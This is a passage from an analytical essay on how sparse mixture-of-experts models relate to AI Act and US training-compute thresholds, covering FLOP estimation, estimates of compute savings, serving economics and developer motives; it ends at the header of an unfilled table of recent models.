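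The study proposes the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in its main text but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller estimate, in its annex. For estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 and 5.0 × 10^24, both averages are about 4 × 10^24. For 3.3 × 10^24 and 9.97 × 10^24, the geometric mean is 5.7 × 10^24 and the harmonic mean is 4.9 × 10^24. All of these are under the threshold. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal to average and accepts either estimation method on its own.

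### What the active-parameter formula leaves out

Six operations per active parameter per token is an approximation. For a sparse model, the obvious things to check are the router, the attention blocks and padding.

The router adds negligible compute. Mixtral's router turns a list of 4,096 numbers into eight scores, so it has about 33,000 parameters in each layer, or about one million over 32 layers, compared with 13 billion active parameters. The active count already includes the router's parameters, because the router processes every token. Picking the highest scores takes a few comparisons per token, too few to count.

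Attention matters more, because its comparisons between tokens add up in long texts. The Commission's footnote on this point appears to contain a mistake. In it, the Commission treats a dense model as large, and these comparisons as negligible, if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has vastly more parameters than that.

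The condition makes sense if it refers to the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A standard layer of width w has about 12w² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24w² operations per token. For an input of n tokens, the comparisons add roughly 2wn operations per token, which is about n/(12w) of that amount.

In Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, the comparisons between tokens add about 4% to the compute on texts of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that only about 5% of the model's training used the longer texts. Their detailed calculation comes to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simpler estimate of 3.8 × 10^25. A developer who trained mostly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation. This holds for both sparse and dense models, since adding experts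 doesn't change the number of comparisons.

Padding arises because chips work fastest on blocks of a fixed size. Some training systems reserve the same number of places for tokens at every expert, and the chips fill any unused places with zeros and multiply them anyway. If a developer reserved a quarter more places than the average expert needs, in a model with Mixtral's proportions, the chips would perform about 22% more operations than the formula gives. That is within the Commission's 30% margin, though it would use up most of it. A developer can avoid much of this waste by letting the size of the blocks vary.

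Padding probably shouldn't count, because multiplying zeros adds nothing to a model's capabilities. The European Commission doesn't discuss padding, but it exempts a similar kind of extra work. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass, and developers need not count the second calculation. The Commission therefore doesn't take "operations performed" quite literally. The hardware-based method counts both kinds of extra work unless the developer subtracts them, which is another reason it gives the higher figure.

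### Experts trained before the sparse model existed

Everything so far assumes that the experts train together from the start. A developer can also initialize the experts of a new sparse model from several finished dense models. In that case Cohere's warning about "independently trained" models does apply, and counting the active parameters in the final training run isn't enough, because most of the compute was used to train the dense models.

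Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. Adding the ten figures gives 10^26, enough to reach the American threshold as well as the European one. They recommend counting only the largest of the ten, arguing that combining models uses existing abilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining many models of similar size. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, although the developer had used 9 × 10^25 in total.

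The Commission takes the stricter view that when a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute used to train them belongs in the cumulative count. On that reading, the ten models together come to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold. A developer who copies a single dense model into eight expert slots would presumably count that model's training compute once, plus any further training, because it trained those parameters only once. Erben and colleagues saw no evidence that combining models in this way would become a common way to avoid thresholds, or that it saves compute.

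## How much training compute does sparsity save?

The proxy gap depends on the compute saving factor k, which is the training compute of a dense model divided by that of a sparse model that performs equally well. For DeepSeek-V3, k is probably less than 18, even though the model stores 18 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token. A dense model with all 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would probably perform better than V3, so a dense model that only matched V3 would need less compute. Estimates of k from controlled experiments on small models range from about 1.4 to 7. Each of those models was trained with less than 1% of the compute at the European threshold.

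In these experiments, equal performance nearly always means equal loss, which measures a model's error in predicting the next token. Researchers train many small models of each design with different amounts of compute and fit a curve to each design's results. The curves give the compute each design needs to reach a given loss, and k is the ratio of the two amounts.

### A factor of seven on the same text

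Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, found the largest saving in a direct test. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, they measure k under the name "efficiency leverage". They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In their main series, they kept operations per token constant and varied the number of experts, so that the share of experts active on each token ranged from 100% (a dense model) down to 0.8%. At every compute budget, loss fell as this share fell, and the advantage over the dense model grew with the budget.

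They then checked their prediction on a larger pair of models. The sparse one, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and the dense one has 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the sparse run took about 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense run about 3.7 × 10^22, or 7.2 times as much. The final losses differed by less than 0.01, and the sparse model scored slightly higher on average across a large set of benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). The gaps were much larger on some individual benchmarks, with the sparse model 16 points ahead on one coding test and 12 points behind on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

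The factor of seven is real, at least for this pair, but neither model used its training compute efficiently. Tian and colleagues also fitted a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. By that rule, the best dense model for the compute used to train the 6.1-billion-parameter model would have had about 30 billion parameters and trained on about 200 billion tokens. Developers often train small models on far more text than such rules recommend, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards, and Tian and colleagues chose their set-up to imitate that practice. A developer who cared only about training compute would compare the sparse model with a better dense one, and might find a different factor.

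Their fitted formula shows how much k depends on the design. For experts of about the best size, which are much narrower than a standard feed-forward network, it simplifies to roughly

k ≈ 1 / (A + 0.016)^(0.076 × log10 C − 1.04)

A is the share of experts that are active on each token. C counts only the compute for forward passes, which is about a third of the training compute that the laws count. At C = 10^22, the exponent is 0.63, and k is about 2.6 with 20% of the experts active, 4.4 with 8%, and 6.9 with 3.1%. The last figure is in line with the prediction that Ling-mini-beta confirmed. An earlier DeepSeek model fits the same pattern. According to Tian and colleagues, it used 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token and performed like a dense model with 7 billion, 2.5 times as many as it used.

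### A factor of about two at equal size

Ling-mini-beta stores nearly three times as many parameters as its dense rival, and all of them have to fit in the chips' memory. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* by giving both designs the same total size. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, and tuned both the dense and the sparse models. The sparse models did best with about 20% of their parameters active.

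The table shows their best sparse model at each size next to two dense models. The error is in bits per character of unseen text, so lower is better.

| Total size | Design | Training compute | Tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Dense | 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 65 billion | 0.4921 |
| 2 billion | Sparse | 9.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 299 billion | 0.4857 |
| 2 billion | Dense | 1.64 × 10^21 FLOP | 114 billion | 0.4808 |
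| 7 billion | Dense | 2.86 × 10^21 FLOP | 68 billion | 0.4736 |
| 7 billion | Sparse | 2.86 × 10^21 FLOP | 316 billion | 0.4543 |
| 7 billion | Dense | 5.45 × 10^21 FLOP | 130 billion | 0.4594 |

Li and colleagues don't report a saving factor, but we can estimate one from the table. At 2 billion parameters, the sparse model did better than the dense model trained with equal compute and worse than the one trained with 1.75 times as much, so k is between 1 and 1.75. Interpolating between the two dense results, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1.4. At 7 billion parameters, the sparse model did better than the dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute, so k is above 1.9. Extending the line through the two dense results gives about 2.4, but this estimate is rougher because it falls outside the measured range.

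The sparse models used 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense models with the same compute, which would be a problem for a developer short of text. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the sparse 7-billion model on the dense model's 68 billion tokens, repeated almost five times. Its error rose to 0.4590, still level with the dense model that had 1.9 times the compute and nearly twice as much text. Repeating the text may have weakened some abilities, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score after fine-tuning was 24.6% with repeated text and 32.9% without. Guessing gets 25%, so none of these small models did much better than chance, and the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones.

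*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted one formula to dense and sparse models together, using more than 280 training runs with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. The formula relates loss to the number of active parameters, tokens and experts, so a developer can use it to find the best combination for a compute budget. For 10^20 operations, it gives 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens for a dense model, and about 670 million active parameters and 25 billion tokens for a model with 32 experts.

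They report savings as percentages of the dense model's compute. A 40% saving, the example they use to explain their chart, means the sparse model needs 6 × 10^19 operations if the dense one needs 10^20, so k is about 1.7. The savings grow with the number of experts and with the compute budget.

A memory limit can reverse the result. With a budget of 10^24 operations and a model that must fit on one 80-gigabyte chip, the formula predicts that a dense model will perform best. With eight such chips, it predicts that a model with 16 experts will. A sparse model small enough for one chip has few active parameters, and a large budget trains them on more text than they can make use of. But 10^24 operations is hundreds of times more than any of the runs behind the formula used, so these predictions are extrapolations. A company training near the legal thresholds can also spread a model over many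 chips, so memory is more of a running cost for it than a hard limit.

### Why the estimates differ

Early work was less favourable to sparse models. Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain size. They had trained every model on the same amount of text, which Tian and colleagues think explains the result. Each expert learns from only some of the tokens, so a sparse model improves more slowly at first and needs more text to reach its best performance. In 2024 Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and found compute savings of more than tenfold at the top of their range.

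Tian and colleagues mostly found a saving of less than tenfold. They point out that the 2024 study started from a sparser design, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32, and used the same training settings (such as the learning rate) for every model. Settings that suit a sparse model may work poorly for a dense one, which would make the saving look larger than it is.

The savings also depend on the size of the experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues made each expert as large as the feed-forward network of a dense model, and they expect smaller experts to increase the savings. Tian and colleagues found that splitting experts more finely lowers loss up to a point and then raises it.

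Studies disagree more sharply about how sparse a model should be. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, an Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), found that with no limit on total size, loss fell steadily as sparsity rose, at every compute budget tested. With total size fixed, loss was lowest at a particular level of sparsity, which was higher for larger models. Li and colleagues found that the best level was about 20% active at every size they trained. They suspect that Abnar and colleagues' larger models were undertrained, since these had up to 30 billion parameters but were trained with only about 10^20 operations each.

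Later studies mostly support Abnar and colleagues. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a team from the Chinese company Tencent ran 446 controlled experiments and found that the best active share shrinks as models get larger. In August 2026, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* refitted Abnar and colleagues' formula to new training runs. At all five budgets, a sparser model with more total parameters and fewer active ones could reach a lower loss. Neither study gives a saving factor, but both suggest that k would be higher for designs sparser than 20% active, if the developer has enough memory.

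Most of the difference between the low and high estimates of k, a factor of two and a factor of seven, seems to come from how sparse the model is and how much memory it may use. Tian and colleagues' full formula, applied to Li and colleagues' best designs, gives about 2.7 for the 7-billion model, close to the 2.4 estimated from the table, and about 2.5 for the 2-billion model, well above 1.4. The limit on total size probably explains much of the gap for the 2-billion model. The smaller sparse model had only about 430 million active parameters and trained on roughly 700 tokens for each, compared with about 240 for the larger one.

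All of these figures compare models at equal loss, but a threshold is supposed to track what a model can do. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on most tests. The sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they perform fewer operations per token when they answer. Writing out their reasoning before answering helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. The saving may therefore be smaller than these figures for some abilities, though longer reasoning could make up part of the difference.

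### What the saving does to a threshold

If sparsity cuts the compute needed by a factor of k, a sparse run that stops exactly at a threshold performs like a dense run at k times the threshold. The table applies this to the estimates above. Its last column compares the saving with general algorithmic progress, meaning the improvements in data, training methods and model design that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, with wide uncertainty.

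| k | Where it comes from | A sparse run at 10^25 FLOP performs like a dense run at | At 10^26 | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Li and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 to 4 months |
| 2.4 | Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6 to 10 months |
| 7 | Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^26 | 13 to 21 months |

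The number of years is log k / log r, where r is the yearly factor. For k = 7 it is about 1.8 years at r = 3 and 1.1 years at r = 6.

To match a dense model trained at the European threshold, a sparse model needs 1.4 × 10^24 operations if k is 7, and about 7 × 10^24 if k is 1.4. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24, so it would match a dense model above the threshold only if k at its scale is more than about 3. The small-model experiments are consistent with k being above or below 3.

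Even the largest of these savings is smaller than the gain from two years of ordinary progress, and developers get most of it once, when they switch from dense to sparse models. Ordinary progress compounds whatever architecture the developer uses. At a factor of 3 a year, it reduces the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 27 in three years. Within a couple of years, general progress would therefore weaken a fixed threshold more than sparsity would.

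The saving from sparsity can't simply be multiplied by the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, because the switch to sparse models is part of that progress. An estimate of the yearly rate that covers sparse models already includes some of the saving. Better sparse designs can also keep adding to the saving, so it is only roughly a one-off.

The saving from sparsity could stay fixed or grow with scale, depending on how sparsity changes the power law that relates loss to compute. This law has a constant factor and an exponent. If sparsity changes only the constant, k is the same at every scale and the threshold shifts by a fixed factor. If it changes the exponent, k grows with the size of the training run. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, gives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant. In Tian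 and colleagues' experiments, however, k rises with compute, which suggests a change in the exponent.

### Can we assume the same savings at the frontier?

The largest run in any of these comparisons is Tian and colleagues' dense model, at about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The European threshold is 270 times higher and the American one 2,700 times higher. Most of the runs used to fit the formulas were smaller. Tian and colleagues tested different designs only up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP by their own count, or about 9 × 10^20 including backward passes.

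Their formula gives a k of about 12 at the European threshold for a model with 3.1% of its experts active. There is no good reason to trust that number, because it comes from extending a fitted line four powers of ten past the data, and the studies disagree on how sparsity's advantage changes with scale. Aidan Clark and colleagues found that it shrinks, though probably because they trained every model on the same amount of text. Abnar and colleagues found that it was about the same at every compute budget, and warned that some of their results might reflect the small scale of their experiments. Tian and colleagues found that it grows, as did Ludziejewski and colleagues.

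Some evidence supports savings at larger sizes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* cites a 2025 study by Krajewski and colleagues that scaled sparse models with small experts beyond 50 billion parameters and found that they could match or exceed dense models at similar or lower active compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* tested its formula on models with more active parameters than those used to fit it, and reports a close fit. Both results make it less likely that the saving disappears as models grow, but neither shows how large it is at 10^25 operations.

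Two practical problems could keep a frontier developer from getting the full saving. First, a sparse model needs more training text. Tian and colleagues' rule for dividing a compute budget, extended to the European threshold, gives about 2.6 trillion tokens for a dense model and 5.6 trillion for a sparse one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so text doesn't seem to be scarce at that scale, but the need grows with the budget and the difference could matter more at 10^26. Second, the sparsest designs need a lot of memory and a lot of traffic between chips. Abnar and colleagues leave out these demands, and a count of operations doesn't include them either. They may lead a developer to choose a less sparse model than the one with the lowest training compute, which means a smaller k.

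A direct test would require training a dense twin of a sparse frontier model, which would be expensive. If k is 7, the dense twin of a sparse model at the European threshold would take 7 × 10^25 operations, or nearly $50 million of chip time at the prices in Jack Clark's 2024 estimate. A company has little reason to spend that on a model it expects to be no better than the one it already has. Until somebody runs this test, 2 to 7 is a reasonable working range for k at the thresholds. The lower end suits models with about a fifth of their experts active, and the upper end suits very sparse models like Ling-mini-beta.

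## Why do developers build sparse models?

The usual reply to the charge that developers build sparse models to avoid regulation is that these models are cheaper to run for customers. This is often true, but it depends on how many people use the model at once. DeepSeek, which has explained its reasons at length, also puts cheaper training first, and the thresholds count training compute.

### What a served token costs

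A language model runs a forward pass for each token it writes. This takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with about six in training, which also needs a backward pass. By this measure alone, DeepSeek-V3 should cost about an eleventh as much to run as the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

But a chip has to read a parameter from memory before it can multiply by it. The chips must also hold every expert in memory, because any token might use it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs nine H100 chips just to store its parameters.

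Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, combines the two costs. For short texts, and ignoring the links between chips, the chip time per token is the larger of:

- reading: bytes of parameters read / (b × memory speed)
- arithmetic: 2 × active parameters / chip speed

Here b is the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together. We take the larger number, not the sum, because a chip can read and calculate at the same time. The chips read each parameter once for the whole batch, so the reading time per token falls as the batch grows, while the arithmetic per token stays the same.

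In a sparse model, the chips read only the experts that at least one request in the batch needs. Let s be the total number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. If the router picks experts at random, the chance that one token skips a given expert is 1 − 1/s, and the chance that all b tokens skip it is (1 − 1/s)^b. The expected share of experts that the chips read is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

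DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so s, the ratio of total to active experts, is 32. The chips read about 3% of the experts for a single request, 64% for a batch of 32 and 96% for a batch of 100.

### A sparse and a dense model of the same size

Suppose a dense model and a sparse model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions each have 671 billion one-byte parameters. The sparse model has about 654 billion parameters in its experts and 17 billion that every token uses, by the same subtraction used earlier for Mixtral.

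Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and sustains 70% of its peak 8-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second and 75% of its memory speed of 3.3 trillion bytes per second. The table applies these assumptions to the two formulas.

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Sparse model, per million tokens | Dense model, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $8.31 | $150.62 |
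| 32 | 64% | $3.04 | $4.71 |
| 280 | over 99.9% | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| 2,000 | 100% | $0.08 | $0.53 |
| 5,100 | 100% | $0.03 | $0.53 |

With one request in the batch, the sparse model is 18 times cheaper than the dense one because the chips read only a small part of it, although both are very expensive. At 280 requests the advantage disappears, because the chips read almost all of both models and reading still takes at least as long as the arithmetic. Beyond that point the dense model gets no cheaper, because arithmetic now limits its speed. The sparse model needs far less arithmetic, so its cost keeps falling until the batch reaches about 5,100 requests, where it is again 18 times cheaper.

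Comparing the sparse model with a dense model of the same total size favors the sparse model, because the dense one would probably perform better. Under the same formulas, the sparse model is more expensive than a dense model with Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters for batches of roughly 30 to 470 requests.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also concludes that a sparse model can spread the work of reading its parameters across a batch of users, as a dense model does, but needs many more users to do so. A company with a popular chatbot has enough users, but a hospital that runs a model on its own servers for a few dozen staff may not.

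Erdil's full model also accounts for the links between chips and for a technique in which a small language model drafts tokens for the large one to check. He assumes that customers will pay a lot for speed and finds the best set-up for each language model. Llama 3.1 405B then generates 61 tokens per second for each request at $1.31 per million tokens, with 58 requests in a batch on 8 chips. DeepSeek-V3 generates 116 tokens per second for each request at $1.10 per million, with 247 requests on 54 chips. The price difference is only 16% because most of the gain from sparsity is in speed.

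### What DeepSeek pays

DeepSeek published figures for its own service on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. An English version is available as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in late February, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each, which comes to $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

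The account gives a writing speed of 14,800 tokens per second and a reading speed of 73,700. The English version attributes these speeds to each H800 chip, but they must be per server, because at those speeds the day's tokens would occupy about 227 servers, almost exactly the number reported.

About 131 of those servers were writing answers, and their share of the bill was roughly $0.30 per million tokens written. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported that, in an independent test with shorter texts, each server of eight H100s wrote 22,300 tokens per second, or about $0.20 per million at the same rent. Both figures are several times the $0.03 in the table, which leaves out the cost of attending to earlier text and of sending data between chips.

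DeepSeek also has enough users to run a sparse model at low cost. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a server generating 14,800 tokens per second was handling about 700 requests at once. The company spreads the model's experts over groups of 18 servers, so each group handles about 12,700 requests. The chips alternate between two batches of about 6,300 requests each, which is more than the 5,100 at which the sparse model in the table reaches its lowest cost.

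For a company of this size, the cost of serving soon exceeds the cost of training. At $2 an hour, the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's training run cost about $5.6 million, and serving V3 and R1 would cost the company that much in 64 days. The comparison leaves out failed runs and research, but a developer that expects to serve a model for a year has good reason to design it to reduce serving costs.

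### When sparsity stops paying

Sparsity saves arithmetic only in the feed-forward networks, because every token still passes through the attention blocks. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, a 2025 paper by the Chinese company StepFun, estimates how many operations several models need to write one token. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 with 8,000 tokens of earlier text is 218 billion operations, about 48 billion of them in the feed-forward networks. With 32,000 tokens, the total rises to about 660 billion and the feed-forward share falls to 7%, so making the experts sparser would save very little. DeepSeek's attention design is an extreme case because it uses more arithmetic in order to store less about the earlier text. In Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, another sparse model, the feed-forward networks still account for about 63% of the operations at 8,000 tokens.

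StepFun concludes that neither total nor active parameter count is a good guide to the cost of generating tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B has 40% fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but StepFun estimates that its theoretical cost is only 10% lower.

The links between chips set another limit. When the experts sit on different chips, each token's list of numbers has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. DeepSeek's engineers worked out what this does to speed in a paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token goes to nine experts, one of which every token uses. A list has about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a link that carries 50 billion bytes per second, that takes

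3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / 50 billion ≈ 121 microseconds

per layer. With two alternating batches and 61 layers, each new token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's newer systems, which connect 72 chips with much faster links, the same calculation allows about 1,200. The engineers call that figure theoretical and say that nobody has tested it.

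Erdil's formula is also optimistic in assuming that tokens are routed to experts at random. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold them finish late while the rest wait. If the busiest chip has twice the average work, that step can take up to twice as long. DeepSeek handles this by storing 32 extra copies of busy experts, which takes more memory. Engineers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) described two new ways of dividing tokens among the copies.

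Software also matters. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips in the first days after its release, and that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26.

### What developers say

DeepSeek's stated reasons only partly support the serving argument. Zhao and colleagues say that the "primary advantage" of a mixture of experts is cheaper training. The second advantage they describe is for people who run a model on their own machine, one request at a time. This matches the first row of the table, where the chips read only a small part of the model. They report that a server costing about $10,000 can run DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second.

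In its account of its inference system, DeepSeek describes how sparsity makes large-scale serving difficult. Each token uses only 8 of 256 experts, so the company needs very large batches to give each expert enough work, and it has to spread the experts over many servers to get those batches. The resulting service is cheap, but DeepSeek does not explain in this account why it chose a sparse model.

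StepFun is a clearer case of a developer designing for serving. Its main goal for Step-3 was to minimise the cost of generating tokens, and it criticises other developers for making models too sparse for current hardware. It thinks DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Moonshot's Kimi K2 may all cost more to run in practice than in theory. Step-3 uses 38 billion of its 316 billion language parameters per token, or 12%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, and StepFun claims it costs about 40% less to run. The comparison favours the company's own model, and most of the saving comes from attention. Still, StepFun accepted slightly more training operations per token than DeepSeek to get a model that suits its chips. Step-3 is a weak test of the legal motive, though, because it would need about 44 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold.

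Independent accounts also cite efficiency as an advantage of sparse models. Guruprakash and Krithika call mixtures of experts the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from its serving cost, but say that this makes the systems harder to operate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) say in *A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* that Mixtral competes with much larger dense models while remaining efficient to run.

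None of these reasons involves the law, but they come from technical papers, and a company that chose a design to avoid regulation would have good reason not to say so in one.

### A better sign of avoidance

The economics suggest one way to tell the motives apart, because a sparse model's training bill doesn't fall as far as its operation count. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes this at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory. In early tests there, adding experts slowed training even though the useful arithmetic per token hardly changed, because the chips still had to store every expert, combine the corrections for its parameters and update those parameters. The researchers call this a "capacity tax" and rebuilt their training software to reduce it.

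A developer that wants to save money would stop adding experts when the extra memory and traffic cost more than the better performance is worth. A developer that wants a low operation count could keep adding them, because memory and traffic don't count toward the legal threshold. So a model would be suspicious if it were sparser than its costs justify and its training compute fell just under a threshold.

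StepFun's complaint that its rivals' models are too sparse is weak evidence of this because it concerns only the cost of generating tokens. A design that is too sparse for serving may still save enough in training to be worthwhile, and cheaper training is the advantage DeepSeek lists first. To apply the test properly, we would need a developer's internal estimates of both costs. *MoRE* (2026) notes that recent designs generally use a smaller share of their experts than earlier ones, but better training software like the Allen Institute's would push cost-conscious developers toward sparser designs anyway.

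### Which came first

The idea of combining expert networks dates from the early 1990s, according to Liu and colleagues. Tao and colleagues trace its modern form to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and others, and credit Google's Switch Transformer with simplifying it. Google built GShard, a large sparse translation system, in 2020 and the language model GLaM in 2021. Liu and colleagues say that GLaM outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 while using much less compute to run. The technique and the argument that it saves money both predate President Biden's executive order of October 2023, so compute thresholds can't explain why developers started building sparse models.

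Compute thresholds could still explain why so many developers adopted sparse models later. Liu and colleagues list 22 well-known open sparse models, at least 20 of which date from December 2023 or later. A suspicious reader could point out that the boom began within two months of the executive order, and in the same month that EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act.

The sizes of the models make it unlikely that developers chose sparsity to avoid regulation. Most models on the list have fewer than 111 billion parameters in total, too few for even a dense model to reach the European threshold on 15 trillion tokens. Mixtral 8x7B, which did much to start the boom, has 47 billion. A dense model of that size would have needed about 36 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so Mistral didn't need sparsity to stay below it. The timing test doesn't rule out this motive for the handful of models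 on the list with several hundred billion parameters, whose dense versions would have come close to the threshold or passed it.

### Scarce chips and export controls

Chinese developers may have another motive. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited which AI chips Nvidia can sell in China, and a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants has a strong reason to get more out of each operation. DeepSeek trained and served V3 on H800s, Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

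The controls favour sparse models by making chips scarce, but they also discourage them by limiting the speed of the links between chips. A sparse model needs less arithmetic but sends more data between chips, and the H800's links are slower than the H100's. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, the company's engineers had to work around this by limiting each token's experts to at most four servers, because they found communication four times as fast within a server as between servers.

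The evidence that export controls led Chinese developers to build sparse models is circumstantial. Zhao and colleagues present their work as a response to limits on memory, computing efficiency and the links between chips, and mention the cost of huge clusters as a barrier for smaller teams. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* says that Chinese developers of open models in 2025 were looking for the best balance of cost and performance, and that a mixture of experts doesn't require the same hardware everywhere. Both accounts are consistent with a shortage of good chips, but also with an ordinary wish to save money. Developers don't need to face a shortage to build sparse models, since American companies such as Databricks, Snowflake and xAI released large ones in 2024 without facing the same restrictions.

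If export controls did push Chinese developers towards sparse designs, then regulation of chips, rather than of models, shaped those designs. This would not count as avoiding a compute threshold, because the developers would have saved operations for lack of chips and would have made the same choice if the EU had never passed the AI Act.

### A gap that nobody intended

There is therefore a fairly strong case that developers do not choose sparsity to avoid regulation. They had the technique before the thresholds existed, they use it in models far too small to be affected, and it saves them money. Developers with few users save less on serving, but they also save on training. A threshold could still have decided the choice for a developer who was already close to undecided.

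A developer's motive does not affect the proxy gap, though. The presumption in Article 51 depends on the amount of compute, so a developer that chose a sparse design only to save money is in the same legal position as one that chose it to avoid the law.

An accidental gap may be harder for a regulator to deal with than a deliberate one. If developers built sparse models to avoid the law, a regulator could remove the incentive by promising to treat sparse and dense models alike. Developers who build them to save money would keep building them, and their operation counts would stay just as low.

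## Do frontier models cross the thresholds even when they are sparse?

The largest closed models, such as xAI's Grok-3, appear to exceed the compute thresholds, so defenders of the thresholds can argue that they still cover the most capable models even though sparse models need fewer operations. That argument is mostly wrong for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 fall near or below the European threshold, and all of them fall well below the American one.

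### How large a sparse model has to be

Developers of several recent open-weight models trained them on about 30 trillion tokens. With that much text, and six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training alone reaches the European threshold at

10^25 / (6 × 30 trillion) ≈ 56 billion active parameters

and the American threshold at about 560 billion. For other amounts of text, you can multiply the active parameters in billions by the tokens in trillions. A product of about 1,670 puts a model at the European threshold, and about 16,700 puts it at the American one.

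Mistral Large 4, which Mistral AI launched in October 2026, is close to the European threshold. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), so training it on about 32 trillion tokens would cross the threshold.

Judging by its training hardware, Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. According to ioplus' *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 50% utilisation they would together reach 10^25 FLOP in about 25 days. In 60 days they would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but using all of it for pre-training would imply some 79 trillion training tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for its largest model. The chips therefore probably didn't spend the full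 60 days on pre-training.

News.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out that Mistral's documents don't give the model's classification under the AI Act. The classification matters because the Act relaxes some duties for freely licensed models unless they pose systemic risk. Mistral concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly.

### Recent sparse models

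The table applies the same formula to other open-weight models. The DeepSeek figures come from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the Kimi figures come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. SemiAnalysis gives the figures for the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimates for three models are rough because they assume 30 trillion tokens.

The top three estimates come from Epoch AI. Dashes mark closed models, whose developers generally don't publish these figures or say whether the model is sparse.

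| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
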